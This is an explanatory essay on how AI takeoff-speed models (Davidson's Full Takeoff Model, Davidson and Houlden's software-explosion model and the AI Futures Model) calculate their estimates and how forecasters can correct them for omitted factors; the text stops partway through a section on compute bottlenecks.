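# How to correct model estimates of AI takeoff speed for known one-sided omissions

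## What takeoff models calculate and what it means for them to be biased

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest share of human mental work to doing all of it, or to far surpassing people at it. Takeoff speed is measured as the calendar time between two stated levels of capability, so a shorter time means a faster takeoff. It matters for planning because a gap of ten months would leave little of the time for legislation and repeated safety testing that a gap of ten years would allow.

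No one has observed a complete AI takeoff, so forecasters estimate its speed with growth models borrowed from economics. In these models, researchers, computer chips and money produce better AI, which then does some of the research. All of these models omit known factors, such as delays in putting new systems to work. If most of the omissions make takeoff look faster than it would be, the estimate needs a correction, and the size of the correction depends on exactly what the model calculates.

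### Where the clock starts and stops

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the necessary number of copies. The starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson says the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might carry AI past 5%, and by 50% the world may already look very different.

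This definition measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A hospital that takes six years to adopt a system therefore does not lengthen takeoff, except indirectly, if slow sales leave less money for the next round of AI development.

Others measure takeoff over different periods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, and Davidson guesses that this would take less than a year. One could also time the rise of economic growth from 5% to 30% a year, which is easy to measure but could lag far behind what AI can do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the coming years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario's takeoff as running from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or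 about one year. The median in Davidson's simulations is about three years, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because his period starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work rather than when companies no longer need human programmers.

Takeoff time depends on the chosen endpoints, even within a single set of simulations. In the Open Philanthropy report, the same simulations give a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research alone. Research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case the measured period starts earlier, when AI is giving less help. Anyone who compares two published takeoff times without matching the endpoints can easily mistake a factor of 1.5 that comes from the choice of endpoints for a disagreement about takeoff speed.

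Takeoff speed also differs from timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. For example, if the effort needed for full automation is held fixed, a smaller gap between partial and full automation makes takeoff faster but may make full automation arrive later, because there is less useful AI along the way to speed up research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers recent evidence that AI is accelerating AI research a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

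### Distance divided by speed

The Full Takeoff Model calculates takeoff time by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do only a fifth of them. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it doubles if a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations. Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible.

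Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between two rough estimates, and he acknowledges that the evidence for it is thin. The first estimate comes from OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training computation of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, a total of about five orders of magnitude. The second comes from human brains. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and a very speculative extrapolation from that suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude.

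The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In Davidson's model, worldwide spending on AI computation doubles about every three years once investors recognize what AI could earn. Computation per dollar initially doubles at about the same pace, and software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Concentrating more of the world's chips on one training run adds further growth until that share reaches a cap. The total is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, or 0.5 on average. At that average rate, growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

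That sum leaves out any help from AI itself, which Davidson includes using a standard method from the economics of automation. If AI takes over half the tasks in some line of work and people move to the other half, output doubles. If the AIs then do far more of their half, output rises further, up to about eight times the original level under Davidson's best guess of how much the remaining human tasks limit output. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³. The boost is between 1.25 and about 2 at 20% automation, and between 4 and 64 at 75%. The same arithmetic applies to research, so most of the acceleration comes as automation nears completion. The full model reduces this acceleration by reserving some tasks for machinery or, in software research, for experiment compute, the limited supply of computation on which researchers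 test new algorithms.

Davidson's eight-year estimate omitted bottlenecks and automation, which have opposite effects on takeoff time. Modelling human investment more carefully, with the bottlenecks included, lengthened takeoff to 12 years. Adding automation then cut it to five. A correction factor is the number by which one multiplies a model's takeoff time to allow for an omission. Here the factors were 1.5 for the bottlenecks and about 0.4 for automation.

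The five-year takeoff comes from one set of best guesses. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Epoch AI, the research institute that wrote the code, reports that the main simulation uses 10,000 samples. The median takeoff falls to about three years, for two reasons. First, the gap cannot exceed the whole distance remaining to full automation, so it is small when full automation is within easy reach. This lowers the typical gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, some samples make research easier to automate than other work. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, one in ten gives a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and one in ten gives a takeoff longer than 12.5 years. These figures are the model's output before Davidson adjusted it by eye.

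A companion page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 3.6 years, 1.24 times the report's 2.9. Since two write-ups of the same model differ by that much, a much smaller correction is hardly worth arguing over.

### Software progress after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) covers a later and narrower period than Davidson's earlier work. The period begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of equal skill, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on, so all further progress comes from better software. Better software means more and better artificial researchers, who improve the software again. The question is whether this loop speeds up or slows down.

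The model has three equations:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, R is research effort, L is cognitive labour, and C is experiment compute, which stays constant. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting pace. The exponent λ represents the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, β represents how improvements get harder to find, and α represents the weight of cognitive labour relative to experiments.

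Substituting the second and third equations into the first shows that software's growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). The time it takes software to double is inversely proportional to the growth rate. So each time software doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite that multiplier in terms of two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα/β:

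next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the number of researchers doubled overnight, and it governs how sharply the pace changes in either direction. Davidson and Houlden put the median of p at 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6, and the median of r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They based the estimate of r on past data on AI efficiency and several adjustments.

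At the median values, each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last (0.966 times as long), but the doublings are short from the start. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At that median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If doublings kept shortening at this rate forever, infinitely many of them would fit into 11 months.

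Since that cannot happen, the model needs a ceiling on software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden place it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. They also lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows down. The results therefore depend heavily on the ceiling, which is the input Davidson and Houlden say they know least about. They estimated it partly by listing ways learning could be more efficient than in a human brain and guessing the size of each.

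In the model, there is a probability of about 60% that some one-year period contains three or more years of AI progress at recent rates, and about 20% that it contains ten or more. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of AI progress here means six years of software improvement. These amounts of progress per year can be translated only roughly into takeoff times. If a higher level of AI is three years of progress at the recent pace beyond full automation of AI research, the chance of reaching it within a year of full automation is at most about 60%, because the fastest year of a run need not be its first. Forethought describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

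The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model simulates both the progress toward automation and what follows it. It starts from measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and extrapolates them to an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff. It then simulates the growth of research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, up to a Superhuman AI Researcher and then superintelligence. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, it lets computing power keep growing. With the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of its builders, the December version gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*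 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. It also made the simulation account for the training needed to put software improvements to use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Priors, posteriors and the logarithm of time

A Monte Carlo simulation outputs a probability distribution, and the standard terms for revising one come from Bayesian statistics. In an invented example, 40 of 100 simulated runs have a fast takeoff and 60 have a slow one, so the prior probability of a fast takeoff is 40%. We then observe that AI is already speeding up research by some large amount, which happens in 8 of the 40 fast runs and 3 of the 60 slow ones. These rates, 20% and 5%, are the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the evidence under each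 hypothesis. Discarding the runs that don't match the observation leaves 11, of which 8 are fast, so the posterior probability of a fast takeoff is 8/11, or 73%.

Forecasters did almost exactly this in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic, an AI company, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and kept only the simulated runs that matched it. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish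 of these forecasters, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

Before filtering, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the set, assigned less than 4% probability to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Perhaps the model is sound and an unlikely outcome occurred, or perhaps the model is wrong, in which case the runs that survive filtering come from the same wrong model. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault but reached no firm conclusion. Filtering only reweights the futures a model already contains, so it cannot add one that the model leaves out. The surprise was in the direction of faster progress, which is a reason to doubt that takeoff models always err on the fast side.

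All of this works better on the logarithm of takeoff time than on the time itself. Davidson's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years. The 90th percentile is 9.6 years above the median and the 10th is only 2.1 years below it, but the ratios are similar, at 4.3 and 3.6. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances, so the distribution is nearly symmetric on a log scale. Logarithms also suit the way the models work, because they calculate time as distance divided by speed, and an error in either one changes the answer by a multiple. In Davidson and Houlden's model, halving the initial speed-up makes every stage of the software explosion take exactly twice as long, so the correction factor is 2 whatever the other inputs are.

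Correcting for some omissions means adding time to the estimate rather than multiplying it. A fixed six-month delay, for instance, would turn Davidson's 0.8 years into 1.3, a factor of 1.6, but 12.5 years into 13, a factor of 1.04. One can still write such a delay as a correction factor, provided the factor is larger for shorter takeoffs.

### Uncertain inputs, known omissions and unknown flaws

For a given takeoff, write T for the true time and M for the time the model would give if someone fed it the best possible inputs. The discrepancy is the gap between them on the logarithmic scale:

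log T = log M + discrepancy

A perfect model with perfect inputs would have a discrepancy of zero. A forecaster considers a model biased when they expect its discrepancy to average something other than zero. If it averages log 1.5, the correction factor is 1.5, and a median of 2.9 years becomes about 4.4 years.

Uncertain inputs are a separate problem. Nobody knows whether r is 0.6 or 2.4, and accounting for missing mechanisms would not settle it. Monte Carlo simulation is designed for this uncertainty and handles it tolerably if the input ranges are unbiased. Modellers sometimes choose inputs that favour a slower takeoff. In most measurements in 2023, algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, but Davidson used 2.5 years to err on the slow side. Davidson and Houlden did something similar with the initial speed-up, centring their range on 8 although most of their estimation methods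 gave figures between 10 and 28. A forecaster who lengthens the takeoff again out of general caution may be adjusting twice for the same concern.

Known omissions are those a paper lists under its limitations. Davidson and Houlden's scenario has no pauses for humans to check safety or legal risk, which makes takeoff look faster than it would be if companies did pause. It also assumes that computing power never grows, which makes takeoff look slower. Davidson and Houlden don't model the mechanics of how AI would improve software either, and as far as they can tell, this doesn't bias the results in any particular direction. Such an omission widens the distribution without moving its centre. Random sampling of the inputs doesn't account for any of the three omissions, because all the runs share them.

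Unknown flaws are mistakes that nobody has listed, and they can become known omissions when someone publishes a paper about them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological development have lacked a parameter for the ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Two equally equipped factories make at least twice as many goods as one, but two equally equipped research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. The exponent λ in Davidson and Houlden's equations already penalises parallel research to some degree, so modellers had not overlooked the problem entirely. Still, a forecaster correcting a takeoff model early in 2026 could not have listed Trammell's version of it. The most a forecaster can do about undiscovered flaws is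 widen the distribution, and shift it only if past models have tended to fail in one direction.

"Optimistic" and "conservative" are ambiguous when they describe the direction of an error in takeoff speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that AI company leaders were "too optimistic", meaning that they expected progress to come faster than it did. In *AI 2027*, though, the more hopeful of the two endings is the one where development slows down. Davidson uses "conservative" for assumptions that make takeoff slower, whereas a safety official planning conservatively would prepare for a fast one. It is safer to say that an omission overstates speed if it makes the model's takeoff too short, so the correction factor is above 1, and that it understates speed if it makes the takeoff too long, so the factor is below 1.

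## Listing what the model leaves out and which way each omission pushes

A list of omissions should start with those reported by the people who built the model, since they know best what they left out. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson lists the limitations of the Full Takeoff Model and says which way fixing most of them would move the results. Davidson and Houlden do much the same for their Forethought model of software progress after full automation. Both lists are incomplete. Davidson mentions only in a footnote that his model leaves out the automation of research outside software and chips. Davidson and Houlden include their assumption that nobody stops for safety or legal checks in the description of their scenario, not in its limitations. A forecaster therefore also has to read the footnotes, definitions and model variants, and write down whatever the model holds fixed.

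Reviewers catch other omissions. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is a questionnaire in which an invited reviewer criticised a draft of Davidson's report, sometimes for making takeoff too fast and sometimes too slow. Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* is AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's review of GATE, a model in which companies invest earnings from AI automation in more chip factories.

Comparing models turns up more omissions, because one model often contains a mechanism that another lacks. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up the design of better chips, but the AI Futures Model leaves that out, and Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant. A forecaster who shortened Davidson's 2023 estimate from the Full Takeoff Model to allow for automated chip research would count that effect twice, so the list should state which model each omission applies to.

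The list of omissions also needs to state which version of the model each entry refers to. The invited reviewer complained that Davidson had switched off the trade-off between training an AI for longer and letting it think for longer, but that trade-off is one of the inputs he varies in the published report.

### The main omissions

| Omission | Model | Effect on the model's estimate | Who says so |
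|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between developing AI and using it | Full Takeoff Model | Overstates speed, but can reverse with other endpoints | Open Philanthropy |
| Time for workers to move to tasks AI cannot do | Full Takeoff Model | Overstates speed | Open Philanthropy |
| Computation spent on producing good training data | Davidson and Houlden | Overstates speed | Forethought |
| Easy software gains used up before full automation | Davidson and Houlden | Overstates speed | Forethought |
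| Human pauses for safety or legal checks | Davidson and Houlden | Overstates speed | Forethought states the assumption; the direction follows |
| Present methods ceasing to yield progress | Davidson and Houlden | Overstates speed | Forethought |
| New paradigms that superhuman AI might discover | Davidson and Houlden | Understates speed | Forethought |
| Growth in computing power after full automation | Davidson and Houlden | Understates speed | Forethought |
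| Automated chip research, chip production and wider economy | AI Futures Model | Understates speed | Lifland |
| A shift to research that needs less experiment compute | AI Futures Model | Understates speed | Lifland |
| Automated research outside software and chips | Full Takeoff Model | Understates speed | Open Philanthropy notes the omission; the direction follows |
| Sudden jumps in capability | Full Takeoff Model | Understates speed | Open Philanthropy |
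| Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale | Full Takeoff Model | Understates speed | *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* |
| AI that works faster or better than people | GATE | Understates speed | Greenblatt, for Epoch AI |
| Data and training environments as a separate input | Full Takeoff Model | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| How returns to research fall near the software ceiling | Davidson and Houlden | Unclear | Forethought |
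| The mechanics of how AI improves software | Davidson and Houlden | No known direction | Forethought |
| Companies' incentives to invest | Full Takeoff Model | None given in the report | Open Philanthropy |

The direction of several of these omissions isn't obvious. Deployment delays, for example, can make takeoff slower or faster. They can slow it because AI that companies are slow to use earns less and helps less with research. Davidson doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, though, because these face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. He also expects the economy to adopt strong AI faster than weak AI, which can make takeoff faster.

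Suppose AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035, and that it takes six years to put the weaker systems to use in the economy but only two for the stronger ones. Capabilities would then go from 20% to 100% of tasks in five years, while the matching economic effects would arrive one year apart, in 2036 and 2037. AI could also do every cognitive task a year before the weaker systems affected the economy. Davidson thinks something like this is plausible, and he expects the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to overpower humanity to be many years shorter than his model implies, and possibly negative.

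Leaving out data could bias a takeoff estimate in either direction, depending on how quickly companies can get more of it. Davidson says takeoff could be slower if data and training environments take a long time to build up, or faster if they don't. He notes that, unlike some of his other inputs, the supply of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years, and overall he counts data gathering among the things that slow takeoff. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland says data could hold progress back more or less than that, but he guesses that modelling it would lengthen timelines a bit.

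Davidson's model assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor however large the training run. The invited reviewer cites measurements of two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The avoidable part of each design's error falls as a power of training computation, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Measured from the point where the two perform equally, an LSTM needs the transformer's computation raised to the power 0.197/0.167, or 1.18, to match it. If training runs grow by a factor of 10¹², the transformer's advantage grows by (10¹²)^0.18, or about 150. With three such advances, Davidson's model would underestimate software progress by a factor of several million.

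That example covers only one pair of designs, and the reviewer is only guessing that a comparable advance might come every five to ten years. The effect also depends on hardware growing, so it would not arise in Davidson and Houlden's model.

### Do most omissions make takeoff look too fast?

Of the 18 omissions in the table, six make the model overstate takeoff speed and eight make it understate it. The exact counts mean little, because splitting one entry into two would change them. But since there are omissions in both directions, the premise that they are one-sided needs an argument.

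The premise that a model's omissions are one-sided looks strongest for the Full Takeoff Model. After Davidson published it, a reader noted that the report discussed only one uncertainty favouring fast takeoff, the chance of a sudden jump, and asked whether someone who thought jumps unlikely should expect a slower takeoff than the model gives. Davidson replied that his conclusions might underestimate takeoff speed in other ways too. He lengthened his estimate of takeoff somewhat to allow for real-world frictions, but also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. A single correction factor can't represent both changes, because the first shifts the middle of the distribution towards slower takeoff and the second adds weight to the fast tail.

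Lifland adjusted the AI Futures Model's takeoff estimate to be slightly faster, and so did Kokotajlo. Lifland wrote in December 2025 that unknown limitations and mistakes probably point toward slower takeoff, but he judged that the omissions pointing the other way were stronger. He gave the most weight to the omission of automation beyond software, meaning chip design, chip production and the economy as a whole. These take longer to speed up than software research, but he thought a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move toward research that depends less on experiments.

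Greenblatt's objections to GATE all imply that it understates speed. He thought it was better than earlier models at showing how automation earns money and how that money becomes chip factories. But he couldn't tell how it handled what he considered the most important questions:

- how returns to software research fall as software nears its limits
- how much better AI gets at research as companies train it with more computation
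- whether AI could build chip factories much faster, or bypass the existing supply chain altogether

He called its assumptions on these points fatal and "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". A model that treats AI as a large supply of ordinary workers will miss most of any acceleration that comes from AI being faster or cleverer than those workers.

Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections. Several times he wasn't sure whether GATE left something out or could account for it with a different parameter value. He also noticed that GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely, but this difference doesn't show whether he or the model is wrong.

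### Five arguments for longer timelines

Trent Kannegieter reviewed the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 and gave five arguments, all for longer timelines. Davidson encouraged him to publish the review and answered most of it in the comments.

Kannegieter expects training data to get worse. AI-written text is spreading across the internet, and models that learn from it gradually lose the rarer parts of what people wrote. Lawsuits could also stop companies from using copyrighted books and pictures. Davidson agreed about the direction but thought synthetic data might turn out better than random internet text. Kannegieter replied that synthetic data would have to match the real world, both in individual items and in their overall distribution.

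Kannegieter also doubts that more computation alone can give 2020-era models common sense. If it can't, full automation has to wait for breakthroughs. Davidson answered that abstraction may come with scale, because understanding causes helps a model predict unseen text. He conceded that new algorithms, such as ones for memory, might still be necessary and could cause significant delays. This argument has held up the worst of the five. Kannegieter wrote that there was no empirical evidence of language models performing any kind of abstraction or generalisation, but such evidence now exists.

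In Davidson's model, automation raises GDP very quickly, and some of the extra output pays for more AI research. Kannegieter expects less growth and says that even a 1.5-fold increase instead of a doubling would weaken every step of this loop. Davidson called his own GDP assumptions aggressive and unrealistic, but doubted that this changes the results much, because the share of GDP invested in AI matters more than GDP itself. Slow growth could matter more if it delayed investors in recognising what AI could earn.

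Kannegieter then argues that rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work, so the model should penalise parallel research more heavily. His heavier penalty delays full automation by five years with Davidson's best-guess inputs, though a commenter who tried it with faster settings got a delay of only two or three. The same commenter asked why AI research should be more wasteful than other research, where firms also keep secrets and investors also know little. Kannegieter's best answer was that hype attracts even more money from uninformed investors to AI, and the commenter accepted that point. Davidson objected that as a field hires more people their average quality falls, but extra copies of an AI are as good as the original. He added that if parallel work is very inefficient, a company gains more by running fewer copies at higher speed, so a heavy penalty would increase the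 boost from full automation.

The last argument concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that the most advanced AI needs. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion would set timelines back by 20 months. One commenter thought new American factories would make an invasion matter less after about five years, and Kannegieter replied that a lot would have to go right for anyone to displace Taiwan. Because an invasion may not happen, a forecaster should account for it mainly in the slow tail of the forecast rather than add the full 20 months to the median.

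### Why a critic's list is a selected sample

Kannegieter set out to give reasons for longer timelines, and he found five of them and none for shorter ones. Each argument may still be right, but because he was looking for reasons in that direction, their agreement is almost no evidence about the model.

Suppose a model has ten omissions, five that make it overstate takeoff speed and five that make it understate it. A critic who expects slow takeoff notices and publishes four of the first kind and one of the second. An equally diligent critic who expects fast takeoff does the reverse. Both lists are accurate, but each makes a balanced model look biased. A one-sided search of a balanced model is about as likely to produce a lopsided list as a fair search of a biased model, so seeing such a list should hardly change anyone's view of which explanation is correct.

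Greenblatt's list is open to the same suspicion, since he expected a much faster takeoff than GATE gives. The invited reviewer's answers are better evidence of balance because they run in both directions. The reviewer thought a new trick, such as a better way of prompting models to reason step by step, might carry AI "over the finish line in the next few years", a possibility the Full Takeoff Model can't represent. But if a model of that type did apply, the reviewer expected takeoff to be slower than Davidson's estimate, because Davidson had probably underestimated the gap between partial and full automation. The reviewer argued that some of the evidence Davidson averaged gave only lower bounds, and that he should have taken the largest of these instead.

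Modellers' own lists of omissions are also skewed. Frictions such as a hospital's slow purchasing office are easy to name because they already exist, but nobody can describe a research method that only a superhuman AI would think of, so the lists tilt toward omissions that overstate speed. A model's purpose also affects what it omits. A modeller studying how AI speeds up AI research will include that feedback and leave out the purchasing office. Greenblatt wondered whether GATE's main audience was academic economists. Such readers might be content with a model whose AI workers resemble human ones, and its omissions would then lean toward understating speed.

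### Inputs that already allow for an omission

A model's results may already account for an omission, because modellers often adjust an input to compensate for something they haven't modelled. Davidson and Houlden warn that earlier AI systems will have used up many of the easier software improvements before full automation arrives, so their simulation overstates what follows. But they had already lowered two inputs for related reasons. They cut r, the returns to software research, from the estimate of about 1.7 that their evidence supported to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen as software improves up to 2030. They also chose their low initial speed-up after noting that weaker systems would already have made the easy improvements.

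A forecaster who lengthens takeoff because of the warning makes a third deduction for much the same thing. Some further deduction may be fair, since the cut in r allows only for software improving at its ordinary pace, and AI help would use up the easy gains sooner. But it should be small. When Davidson and Houlden made a version of the model that simulates the approach to full automation, they no longer needed the discount and put r back to 1.7. They also moved the software ceiling further from the new starting point. This version produced a more dramatic explosion than the main one.

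Deployment is harder to correct for because Davidson's model already partly accounts for it. Fitting AI into part of a job can take a lot of reorganisation, so AI that meets his one-year standard for being put to use must already be fairly capable. Davidson therefore chose a smaller gap between the starting point and full automation, which shortens takeoff. The invited reviewer doubted that a smaller gap is a good substitute for a delay. Growth that heads toward infinity requires the time between inventing an improvement and using it to shrink toward zero, so a minimum delay of even a few weeks rules out such growth, which a smaller gap does not do. The reviewer also pointed out that Davidson allows for a shortage of robots by reserving a larger share of work for physical capital, so a separate correction for robots would count the shortage twice.

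Other cautious inputs, such as Davidson's slow rate of algorithmic progress, don't correspond to any particular omission. Epoch AI's later figures suggest that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. An error of that size could outweigh several frictions. It is cleanest to replace the cautious input with a best guess and rerun the model before correcting for what is missing.

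### Later AI can mean faster takeoff

An omission changes takeoff time only if it moves the start and end of takeoff by different amounts. If AI reaches 20% automation in 2030 and 100% in 2035, takeoff lasts five years. A shortage that pushes the first date to 2033 and the second to 2036 delays both milestones but shortens takeoff to three years. A shortage that delays both dates by two years leaves takeoff unchanged.

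Kannegieter's arguments therefore need sorting before anyone uses them to correct estimates of takeoff speed. An invasion of Taiwan before takeoff begins could delay its start and end about equally. Only an invasion during takeoff would clearly lengthen it. If AI still needs a breakthrough in reasoning, takeoff could be shorter. One commenter expected researchers, with AI's help, to discover a new design that reasons far better and needs much less data and computation, and thought this would be a sudden break from the existing trend. In that case, AI would spend longer as a modest tool and then improve very quickly.

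Lifland estimated later timelines than the AI Futures Model, citing unknown mistakes and data bottlenecks, but a faster takeoff. He adjusted the two differently because an omission can affect one more than the other. For example, automated chip production can do little until AI is good enough to run it, so leaving it out hardly affects the date when takeoff begins but may affect what happens afterwards much more.

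### A procedure for judging the net direction

Davidson's report is a good precedent for a balanced search. He made the strongest case he could for a fast takeoff, then did the same for a slow one. The case for a fast takeoff includes the chance of sudden jumps and the incentive to raise investment very quickly. The case for a slow takeoff includes the decades AI took to go from weak human play to the best in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson then gave possible replies, including that AI passed much faster through the narrower range of professional players. A forecaster can search for omissions in the same balanced way, in five steps.

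1. Write down the version of the model and the two endpoints, and whether the endpoints refer to what AI can do or to its effects on the economy.
2. Search only for omissions that overstate speed. Ask what could hold up each step in the model, and read critics who expect a slow takeoff.
3. Search only for omissions that understate speed, and spend as long on it. Ask what else AI would speed up if it were as capable as the model assumes, and read critics who expect a fast takeoff.
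4. Beside each entry, write down any input that the modellers have already shaded for the same reason, and cross out the entry if the input covers it.
5. Judge the net direction separately for the median, the fast tail and the slow tail, leaving the unclear entries to widen the distribution.

These steps give a different answer for each of the three models. The Full Takeoff Model probably overstates speed at the median and understates the chance of a very short takeoff, as Davidson concluded, although the slow rate of algorithmic progress he assumes offsets some of the frictions. The AI Futures Model more likely understates speed, if Lifland is right that automation would spread to chips and the wider economy soon enough to matter.

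Davidson and Houlden's model holds computing power constant, which they call an obviously conservative assumption, and its inputs already account for much of the loss of easy gains. So the main reason to expect a slower takeoff than they calculate is that AI companies might pause. A forecaster who expects no pauses should treat their estimate as too slow, and one who expects long pauses for safety checks should treat it as too fast.

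## Estimating how large each omitted effect is

If every omission from a model could only slow takeoff down, a forecaster would know that the true takeoff was longer than the model's, but not by how much. The Full Takeoff Model gives a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years. That 10% would become an upper limit, and the real chance could be 9% or 0.1%. The median would be at least 2.9 years, but it could be three years or thirty. To shift the forecast, the forecaster has to estimate how large each effect is and how it varies with the length of the takeoff.

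### Factors, delays and ceilings

Some omitted effects lengthen a takeoff by the same proportion, whatever its predicted length. If AI research always went at two-thirds of the pace a model assumes, every takeoff would take 1.5 times as long as the model predicts.

Some omitted effects add a fixed delay. Suppose companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each of three successive generations of AI, and work stopped during each wait. The waits would add six to nine months in total. That would make a one-year takeoff 50% to 75% longer, but a ten-year takeoff only 5% to 8% longer. Fixed delays therefore matter most in fast takeoffs, which leave the least time to prepare.

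A model may also omit a ceiling on how fast AI can progress or on how far it can go. A ceiling on speed lengthens the fastest takeoffs but doesn't affect slow ones. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* examines ceilings on how far AI can go. Such a ceiling affects takeoff time only if the chosen endpoint is near or beyond it.

Here is one example of each applied to takeoffs of three lengths:

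| Omission | 1-year takeoff becomes | 3-year takeoff becomes | 10-year takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| Fixed delay of six months | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 10.5 years |
| Speed limit that rules out anything under 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 3 years | 10 years |

All three turn a one-year takeoff into 18 months, so an expert who has thought only about fast takeoffs can't tell them apart. It is better to ask about two lengths, such as one year and ten. (The table simplifies the speed limit. Progress would probably slow as it neared the limit, so some longer takeoffs would stretch a little too.)

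The effect of a delay also depends on what triggers it. A ten-year takeoff would probably contain more than three generations of AI. If companies needed a year of work for each generation and then waited 60 days, the total delay would grow in proportion to the takeoff, multiplying its length by about 1.16.

### How far labour can replace experiment compute

AI research takes both thinking and experiments, so a company with a million artificial researchers might still lack the compute to test their ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, while below 1 they are complements. At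 zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, where adding a second driver to a lorry doesn't increase deliveries.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies the standard formula to AI research, giving the two inputs equal weight:

pace of progress = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

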